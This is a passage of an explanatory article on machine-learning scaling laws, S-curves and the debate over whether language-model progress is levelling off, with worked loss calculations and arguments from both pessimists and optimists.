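# Diminishing returns and S-curves in machine-learning scaling: whether model performance is levelling off, and whether errors can fall far enough for critical uses

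## Scaling laws, S-curves and what counts as a plateau

In machine learning, scaling means giving a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data and more computation. Large language models improve with scale in a regular way, but each further gain of the same size takes more computation than the last. Some people conclude from this that progress is levelling off or soon will, while others see no levelling in the same models. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what people measure and what they measure it against. A second dispute is about whether a model that keeps improving will ever fail rarely enough for work in which a single failure can kill someone or lose a fortune.

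### Training and loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The classic scaling laws describe only this stage. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers or actions that succeed. The finished model also uses computation each time it answers, and this inference compute grows when the model reasons at length or makes several attempts. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it.

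Their measure of performance is the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The penalty for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave "chocolate" a 50% chance, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and zero if it was certain. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over a long text. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat per token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

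A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7, which is the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses from different model families are hard to compare. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises this objection and also objects that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

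### The 2020 power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law as any one of model size, data or computation grew, provided the other two did not hold it back. For computation the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training computation (spent on a model of the best size for that budget), and C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, is what matters. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4%. Ten times the computation cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million times, if the law held that far.

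Returns diminished from the beginning, as Kaplan and colleagues noted. People were impressed by how regularly the loss fell. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line across eight orders of magnitude of computation, with no visible bend.

The curve must eventually flatten, though, because the formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero, and even a perfect reader of English can't know for certain which word comes next. In the 2020 paper, the laws for computation and data contradict each other beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training (about 9 × 10^23 operations), at a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance around there, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 6 × 10^23 operations, and by then the training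 recipe behind the estimate had turned out to be wrong.

### The 2022 formula and a worked example

According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the training steps). The earlier group had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters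 and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

Their formula for the loss has a floor built in:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.
- E = 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain for an ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the "entropy of natural text".
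- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 set the penalty for a model of limited size.
- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 set the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

Chinchilla's own numbers make a good example. With N at 70 billion and D at 1.4 trillion, the size penalty comes to 0.083 and the data penalty to 0.163:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now suppose a developer has ten times the computation and splits the increase evenly, so that N and D each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model has 221 billion parameters and sees 4.4 trillion tokens:

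1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the computation reduced the loss by only 4%, because 87% of the original 1.94 was irreducible, meaning no amount of scale could remove it. The reducible part fell by 29%, from about 0.25 to 0.17. Two more tenfold increases would bring the total loss to 1.81 and then 1.78.

Kaplan and colleagues had already argued that the second percentage, measured from the floor, is more meaningful. They pointed out that adding random text to the end of every passage would raise the loss by a constant without making any model worse. They also suggested that a small decrease in the distance from the floor might accompany a large change in what a model can do, but this is only a possibility, and neither formula includes performance on tasks.

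The distance from the floor is only as good as the estimate of the floor, and the first estimate was off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the original runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Two mistakes explain the gap. The 2022 paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best answer, because the team had averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the original lead authors confirmed this.

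With the corrected constants, the loss in the example above starts at 1.97 and falls to 1.92. The correction raises the irreducible share from 87% to 92% and shrinks the part that scale can still remove by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. The practical advice still holds, and the corrected constants fit it better. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original constants implied about 70.

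Both formulas are now dated, and the values 1.69 and 1.82 each apply to one corpus and one way of splitting it into tokens, so neither is a universal constant. The general form has held up fairly well as a guide to dividing a computing budget, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that guidance robust. It is less reliable for forecasting. The 2022 formula fits its own data closely, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates in computation, and a newer law in *Skaling* (2026) extrapolates with smaller errors in most tests. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law, so the pattern might stop holding without much warning.

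### The S-curve

People who expect progress to level off often have a different shape in mind. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then flattens toward a ceiling. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

f(x) = K / (1 + e^(−r(x − x₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness, and x₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and is steepest. Equal steps along the horizontal axis bring increasing gains up to x₀ and diminishing gains after it.

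A power law never turns from growing to diminishing returns. In the worked example, the loss falls by 0.07 with the first tenfold increase, then by 0.05, then by 0.04, and the improvements would shrink in the same way from any starting point. Diminishing returns are therefore evidence for an S-curve only if returns were growing earlier. A limit doesn't distinguish the two shapes either, because the 2022 formula approaches its limit, E, without passing an inflection point.

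A power law and an S-curve can be the same curve plotted on different axes. If a test score follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of computation, then near the top the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of computation. Plotting the score against log-computation gives an S, while plotting the last few percent of errors against computation, with both axes logarithmic, gives a nearly straight line.

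The early part of an S-curve looks exponential and gives almost no information about the ceiling. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. By the time a pure exponential would have reached 8, the first stands at 7.5 and the second at 7.9. The noise in real measurements of AI progress is much larger than that difference. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to METR's data, and warns that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

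### What is levelling off

A useful definition of a plateau is a stretch in which a named measure barely improves while a named input keeps growing. A claim of a plateau should name both, because "AI has plateaued" could mean at least five different things depending on the measure alone.

Pretraining loss can stay flat while models improve, because it doesn't reflect gains from post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures this effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that reason at length, scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast with pretraining loss held fixed as they did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%). Ivanov acknowledges that it is an open question whether this figure applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

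A benchmark score is almost certain to plateau because it cannot pass 100%. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the usual time before a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A plateau at that point reflects the test's upper limit and does not show that the models have stopped improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get around that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that came out of educational testing, where different students sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and estimates all of them together so that

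expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function again, with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point where the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope varies a lot between tests. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on the scale, but a model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. ECI has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

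To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against task length. Task length is the time the task takes a human, and agents usually take much less. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. An agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

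The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any given set of tasks can only measure it up to a certain length. METR warned that its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November 2026 update added much longer tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

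The table shows four hypothetical models, each 10 ECI points above the last. The scores come from the logistic formula for ARC-AGI. The time horizons double with about every 5 ECI points, a rough relation that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. That relation may well have changed since, so the last column is only an illustration.

| ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | 50% time horizon, compared with the first model |
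|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 1× |
| 150 | 72% | 4× |
| 160 | about 95% | 16× |
| 170 | about 99% | 64× |

The score rises by 4 points between the last two rows and appears to have plateaued, but ECI rises by another 10 points and the time horizon quadruples.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of these columns is the true scale. Equal steps in ECI are equal because of modelling assumptions, much as with IQ points, and prediction loss relates to ability in some unknown non-linear way. The essay also suggests that ECI and the time horizon could speed up together because of a shared flaw in the tests. The objection to these scales weakens claims of acceleration as much as claims of slowdown. It matters less for the observation that newer models do things older ones could not, which doesn't require a scale.

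Economic use, meaning how much paid work the models do or how much customers spend on them, is further removed again. METR lists reasons why an agent with an 8-hour horizon can't simply take over jobs. METR's test tasks resemble what a new hire without background knowledge could do, come mostly from software and related fields, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. Use could therefore stall while every technical measure climbs. It could also keep growing for years after the models stopped improving, as firms worked out how to use them.

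### Levelling off against what

The horizontal axis causes as much confusion as the vertical one. In the worked example, the first tenfold increase in computation adds nine times the original amount and lowers the loss by 0.07. The third adds 900 times the original amount and lowers the loss by 0.04. On a linear scale of computation, the curve drops and then runs almost flat. On a logarithmic scale, it slopes gently down all the way across, so a critic and an enthusiast can draw different charts from the same formula.

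Returns on money differ from returns on computation, because the price of computation changes and better methods reduce how much of it a given result needs (researchers call this algorithmic efficiency). A fixed scaling law can therefore look discouraging per operation but much less so per dollar.

The shape of a loss curve plotted against time depends on what developers chose to do. If they multiply their budgets every year, a slow power law turns into steady annual progress. If they stop increasing their budgets, the loss flattens even though the law hasn't changed. If they find a better method, the loss falls faster than the old method's law would allow. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives loss figures that can be plotted by date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that they fell by about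 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The dates alone don't show whether returns were poor in the slow years or OpenAI put its effort elsewhere. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations.

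## The case that returns to scale are running out

Pessimists about scaling make claims of different strengths. Some claim only that each gain takes more resources than the last, which follows from the fitted formulas. Others claim that recent gains are smaller than those formulas predict, and a few sound as if they expect useful progress to stop. Most of the people in this section accept the first claim and reject the others.

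### The price of halving the loss

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known version of the arithmetic in an essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He takes the 2020 law, in which loss falls with computation to the power 0.050, and turns it round to ask what a given improvement costs. If accuracy, a, is 1 divided by the loss, then a grows as C^0.05. Solving for the computation gives

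C = k × a^20

where k is a constant, and the 20 is simply 1/0.05. Halving the loss doubles a, so it multiplies the computation by 2^20, about a million. For data the power is about 11 and for parameters about 13.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of the result they want. Ord points out that they rarely have powers above 3 in mind, and he calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 used about 70 times the computation of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, each of those jumps would cut the loss by only 19%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the loss once and that the next halving would take another millionfold increase in computation. He said "probably it's game over" at the halving after that.

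He thinks better methods help less than one might hope, because they lower k but don't change the power of 20. He cites estimates that training computation was growing fourfold a year while better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. Together these multiply effective computation by 12 a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase would take about five and a half years and 2,200 times the physical computation, which is still an enormous increase.

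The millionfold figure also depends on the 2020 law having no floor below which loss cannot fall. The 2022 formula has one, and it is high enough that no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss. Because the 2022 curve bends away from a straight line, Ord concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. But halving only the loss above the floor takes about 100 times Chinchilla's computation with the original constants, and about 50 times with the corrected ones, if the model and its data grow in equal proportion. Returns on that measure still diminish, but far less steeply.

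### Money, power and text

Each further gain from scaling requires more inputs than the last, so developers can keep improving models this way only while those inputs keep growing. Fourfold growth a year is about a thousandfold every five years, and very few things that cost money can grow that fast for long.

Electricity is one limit on scaling. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State. A thousand times that capacity would be several times what the world generates. Much of a thousandfold increase in training compute would therefore have to come from more efficient chips, although a single training run could also use a larger share of existing capacity.

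Money is another limit. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and its third report came out in November 2026. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found that computation for frontier models costs too much, that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin adds that US voters had just rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so local politics may limit construction before money does.

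Ord is less sure that money will run out soon. The early believers in scaling saw that a large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. If a model's financial value rises much faster than its test scores, revenue from each generation can fund the next until scaling reaches some physical limit.

The stock of human text is harder to enlarge. In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, training once on the whole stock would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, some 1,300 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If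 training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, it will reach that level in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text per parameter would use up the stock sooner.

In Stanford HAI's predictions for 2026, one expert thought the field had already reached "some amount of peak data". The obvious substitute is synthetic data, or text generated by models. Data Stewards reports in a commentary on Stanford's AI Index that mixing synthetic data with real text can speed up training but does not beat training on high-quality real text. It adds that training on synthetic data alone works only in narrower or smaller settings, and concludes that AI may be approaching a "structural ceiling".

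That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. If the corrected 2022 formula held up to 300 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited data would fall to about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. By then, more text of the same kind would barely reduce the loss. The figure is only a hint, because the extrapolation is long and these formulas forecast poorly. A shortage of text also limits only the stage of training that learns from text, and developers have other stages.

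### From small exponents to unreliable science

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge the same exponents by the standards of physical simulation, where researchers rate a method by how fast its error shrinks as they add resources. With a common grid method in one dimension, the error falls as the square of the number of grid points, so halving it takes 1.4 times as many points. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, need four times as many samples to halve the error, which researchers already consider slow. Coveney and Succi give language models an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources.

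Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the models handle high-dimensional data better than grid methods do. Grid methods get much worse as the number of dimensions rises, and a text of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To match a scaling exponent of 0.1 there, a grid method would need an order of accuracy of 100, when 2 is typical. They also found no sign of the scaling law breaking over nearly six orders of magnitude. But they argue that improvement under the law is too slow, so that raising reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

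Coveney and Succi also suggest a cause for the small exponents. A language model turns inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that do not, and these include more extreme values. They think this gives the model much of its power to learn and may also make its errors pile up. They call this mechanism a "likely candidate" but have not shown that it produces the small exponents. They add that larger datasets contain more coincidental correlations, and that models trained on their own output can degenerate.

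The argument treats the loss as if it were a simulation's error, which Coveney and Succi concede is "not entirely correct". Zero error in a simulation means a perfect answer, whereas pushing a language model's training loss too low can make its results worse. Coveney and Succi conclude that a falling loss doesn't prove that predictions are getting better, but by the same reasoning a slowly falling loss doesn't prove that predictions are improving slowly. The loss penalises a model for being unsure which of two synonyms comes next, even if the model gets the chemistry right.

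They also point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. By their account, it was better at writing and expressing empathy, but showed no substantial gain in mathematics or science. This is decent evidence that pretraining alone was giving poor value in early 2025, but it was a poor predictor of what AI would do next. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, the AI100 panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming.

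Critics of the 2025 paper objected that the loss has a floor and was never supposed to reach zero. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor makes things worse. They write the loss as

L(N) = p + (1 − p) / N^α

where N is the scale, L is measured as a fraction of its value at N = 1, and p is the floor on the same measure. They then ask how steeply the total loss falls at each scale. With α at one third (roughly the 2022 value) and a floor of just 1%, the effective exponent is 0.17 when N is a million and 0.03 when N is a billion. So the small exponents are what one should expect from a steep law sitting on a floor.

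The algebra is right, but it counts the floor as model error. In Kaplan and colleagues' example, adding random text to every passage would lower the effective exponent without making any model less accurate.

Succi and colleagues' second argument, borrowed from a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, is that small exponents are a property of the data. Suppose the data vary in only d independent directions. Dividing that space into N small cubes of side s gives N = s^(−d). Fitting a straight-line approximation inside each cube leaves a squared error that shrinks as s^4, which is N^(−4/d). The exponent 4/d falls below 0.1 once d exceeds 40, and Succi and colleagues put d at about 100 for modern chatbots. Rougher data, such as those from turbulent fluids, would lower the exponent further.

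If this held, better engineering could do little to change the exponent. But Succi and colleagues themselves describe 4/d as a lower bound, meaning the exponent is at least that large, so it can't establish that the exponent must be small.

The central claim of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) is that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size or design, and that generating text piece by piece lowers this ceiling further because errors compound. On this theory, scaling brings models closer to the ceiling at a rate that depends on how much structure the tasks share. Low ceilings would matter a great deal for critical uses, but the existence of a ceiling does not determine how high it is.

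### Warnings from 2020 to 2026

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues found that progress in all five areas of machine learning they studied depended heavily on more computation. They warned that continuing along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. In a 2021 article they estimated that halving the error rate in image recognition takes more than 500 times the computation. Scaling still continued after the 2020 warning, with GPT-4 using 70 times as much computation as GPT-3.

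The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more direct prediction in "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that the measures which had improved with scale didn't capture real comprehension. In Fortune (2025), he wrote that the trend had seemed true for a while but that he "always knew it couldn't last forever". GPT-4 appeared a year after the original article, so any wall was further off than the title suggested.

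In November 2024 the press reported that progress was slowing at AI laboratories. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. These reports are the main source for the idea that gains had begun to fall short, but they compared the models with people's hopes, not with the predictions of a scaling law. That comparison requires a model's loss and the amount of computation used to train it, and the reports included neither. OpenAI's later loss figures are a more direct test.

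Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that same month that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in an age of discovery. In a conference talk in December 2024, he compared data to a fossil fuel and said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of text was not. A year later, he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the remaining progress would have to come from research. His view carries weight because he had previously bet on scaling, although by then he also ran a company that was betting on a different approach.

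The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. One of her arguments is that small recent models often beat much larger older ones. This is good evidence that methods have improved and that size alone is an unreliable measure of ability. It is weaker evidence that returns to scale are running out, because developers could apply the better methods to large models too.

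The AI100 report is milder than the headlines about it. According to the first of the twelve takeaways Smith lists, scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", and these constraints are moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. According to the last, the pace of development has been unprecedented and, if it continues, the next five years will be just as surprising. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk on the report that raised the question of why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

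These people expect progress from adding scale alone to stop, but none of them predicts that useful progress will stop altogether. Several name something they think will replace scale.

| Who | Does each gain cost more? | Do gains fall short of the fitted law? | Will useful progress stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Yes, about a millionfold per halving of loss | No, the laws have been smooth and long-lasting | Not necessarily; a more efficient approach may exist |
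| Thompson and colleagues | Yes | No such claim | Only along the lines of 2020 |
| Coveney and Succi | Yes, about a thousandfold per halving | No, they found no break | Scale alone won't reach scientific reliability |
| Marcus | Not his main point | He predicted that the trend would fail | Scale alone won't bring comprehension |
| Press reports of late 2024 | Yes | They reported gains below expectations | No such claim |
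| Sutskever | Yes, as text runs short | No such claim | No, research takes over |
| Hooker | Yes, relative to other methods | She doubts that the law is a reliable guide | No, progress comes from other methods |
| AI100 panel | Yes | No such claim | No, the frontier moves to reasoning |

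## The case that progress continues through successive improvements

Most pessimists expect something else to drive progress once scaling alone stops yielding worthwhile gains. Optimists agree that every method has diminishing returns. They add that researchers have so far kept finding new methods as gains from the old ones levelled off, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this to stop at any particular date.

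### Returns that diminish on schedule

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner wrote a post for Econlib about reports that OpenAI's Orion had disappointed. He compared a language model to an economics student who has absorbed ten good textbooks and would probably not even double that knowledge by reading a hundred more. Gwern Branwen, a writer and early champion of scaling, answered in the comments that people in AI already knew this in detail: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured how fast returns diminish and used the resulting power laws to design their models.

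Gwern's note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that the phrase should properly mean a model doing worse than the power law predicted, and that only such a result would be news. He thought the rumours about Orion might describe such a result, but they were too vague for him to tell. The model might have learned less from its training than the law predicted, in which case the law would have failed. It might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on tests, in which case lower loss would no longer have brought greater ability. Or OpenAI might not have scaled up very much. Gwern estimated that each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times the computation of the one before, so a run only ten times larger should bring a smaller and perhaps disappointing gain.

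This is a fair answer to anyone who presents diminishing returns as a discovery, but not to Ord, who agrees that the scaling laws have held and calculates from them that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. On the compute required, Gwern replies that computing has always worked this way. A browser uses more computation to animate a tab icon than NASA used to reach the moon. Each operation now achieves far less, yet computers matter far more because operations became so cheap.

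He was also not worried about running out of text. People had claimed since 2020 that developers had used it all, but the standard web collection, Common Crawl, did not even include Twitter. Developers trained on a few million books, while Google had scanned the text of perhaps a few hundred million. He said they could also license newspaper archives, or pay graduate students $20 an hour to write a thousand good words. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy about 50 billion words, or roughly 5% of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, so paid writing can improve the quality of a corpus but can't add much to its size.

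### How flattening curves add up

Progress can continue despite diminishing returns if computation gets cheaper or if researchers switch to a new method when the old one levels off. If each method follows its own S-curve, overall performance can keep growing at a steady rate even though the gains from each method level off.

Suppose that earlier methods already supply a performance of 1, in some unit that has no ceiling. Four new methods then arrive two years apart. Each follows a logistic curve, with heights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and midpoints at years 1, 3, 5 and 7:

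contribution = height / (1 + e^(−2(t − midpoint)))

where t is the time in years. With this steepness, a method goes from 12% to 88% of its full height in the two years around its midpoint.

| Year | Earlier methods | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 4 | Height 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 4.3 |
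| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.52 | 0.95 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 7.05 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.98 | 16.0 |

The total roughly doubles every two years until year 8. Anyone who studies a single method during that time will correctly report that it has flattened, even though the total is still growing.

In the last row, no fifth method arrives, and the total grows by 6% in two years. To stay on trend, the total needs a fifth curve of height 16, as much as all the earlier curves combined. If that curve has its midpoint at year 9, the total at year 10 is about 30. If it comes two years late, the total is 18 at year 10 and doesn't reach 30 until year 12. The argument therefore holds only if a next method exists, researchers find it in time, and, for exponential growth, it is twice as large as the last.

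How large each new improvement must be depends on the scale used to measure performance. S-curves of equal height, starting at equal intervals, add up to a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a straight line in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they placed the best models of each year on the scale that became the ECI. To continue the trend on that scale, the next method only has to add as much as the last one did.

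There is at least one recent case of a new method arriving in time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A longer record is less regular. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the landmarks on the way to current language models:

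- neural networks (1950s)
- networks with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer, the design behind current language models (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- models that reason at length before answering (2024)

The recent gaps are short, which is encouraging, but anyone drawing up such a list will remember recent steps better than old ones. The list also has no entries between 1967 and 2010.

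Successive technologies raised the airspeed record for decades, but the increases eventually stopped. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander describes three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, until the last one topped out at about 3,500 km/h. He says the record still stands because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next generation.

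### Guessing how long a trend will last

In that essay, Alexander mainly criticizes how people use the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees with the slogan, since physical or practical limits eventually stop any growth, but he objects that people who repeat it tend to assume the curve will bend at about the time they are looking at the chart.

He collects cases in which forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend was about to level off. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling. Year after year, the World Energy Outlook forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team at Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released was well off their forecast.

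These examples show that people can predict a levelling-off much too early. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. For that, he would also have to count the forecasters who correctly predicted a levelling-off and those who wrongly expected a trend to continue.

He says the best way to predict when the curve will bend is to understand what drives the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will peak. AI forecasters know this kind of thing about data centres and their cost. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around a shortage of data, and nobody really knows why scaling laws work.

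For someone who understands nothing about the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He explains it with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive at the very end of an enormous wait. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely. The mathematics assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment. For a trend that has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is then

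t / (t + x)

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so t is 7. The rule then gives the trend a 7/9 chance, or about 78%, of continuing for another two years. The median remaining duration is seven years, and the rule gives only a 41% chance that the trend lasts another ten.

The estimate depends on the starting date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which lowers the chance from 22% to 18%. But his rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's figures show a change in April 2024. That was about two years before he wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. It doesn't predict the direction of that change, which could be upward, as in 2024.

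A second problem is that Alexander uses both the median and the phrase "on average". Under the formula above, the median and the average are very different, because a few extremely long-lived trends make the average infinite. In a similar distribution with an average remaining life of seven years, the median drops to 2.9 years and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%. Nothing about AI determines which version to use, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the distribution would mean here.

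People also probably don't observe a trend at a random moment in its life, since they write about fads mostly when the fads are near their peak. And the rule fails badly for anything with a known limit on its lifespan. For example, a 90-year-old can't expect to live to 180. Spending on AI can't quadruple every year for long, so growth that depends on spending has a similar limit. Alexander would accept that, since he offers the rule only for cases of ignorance. I think the rule is most useful as a check on people who are confident that the bend is imminent but have no model of what will cause it. It is a much weaker reason to expect seven more years.

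### How fast methods improve

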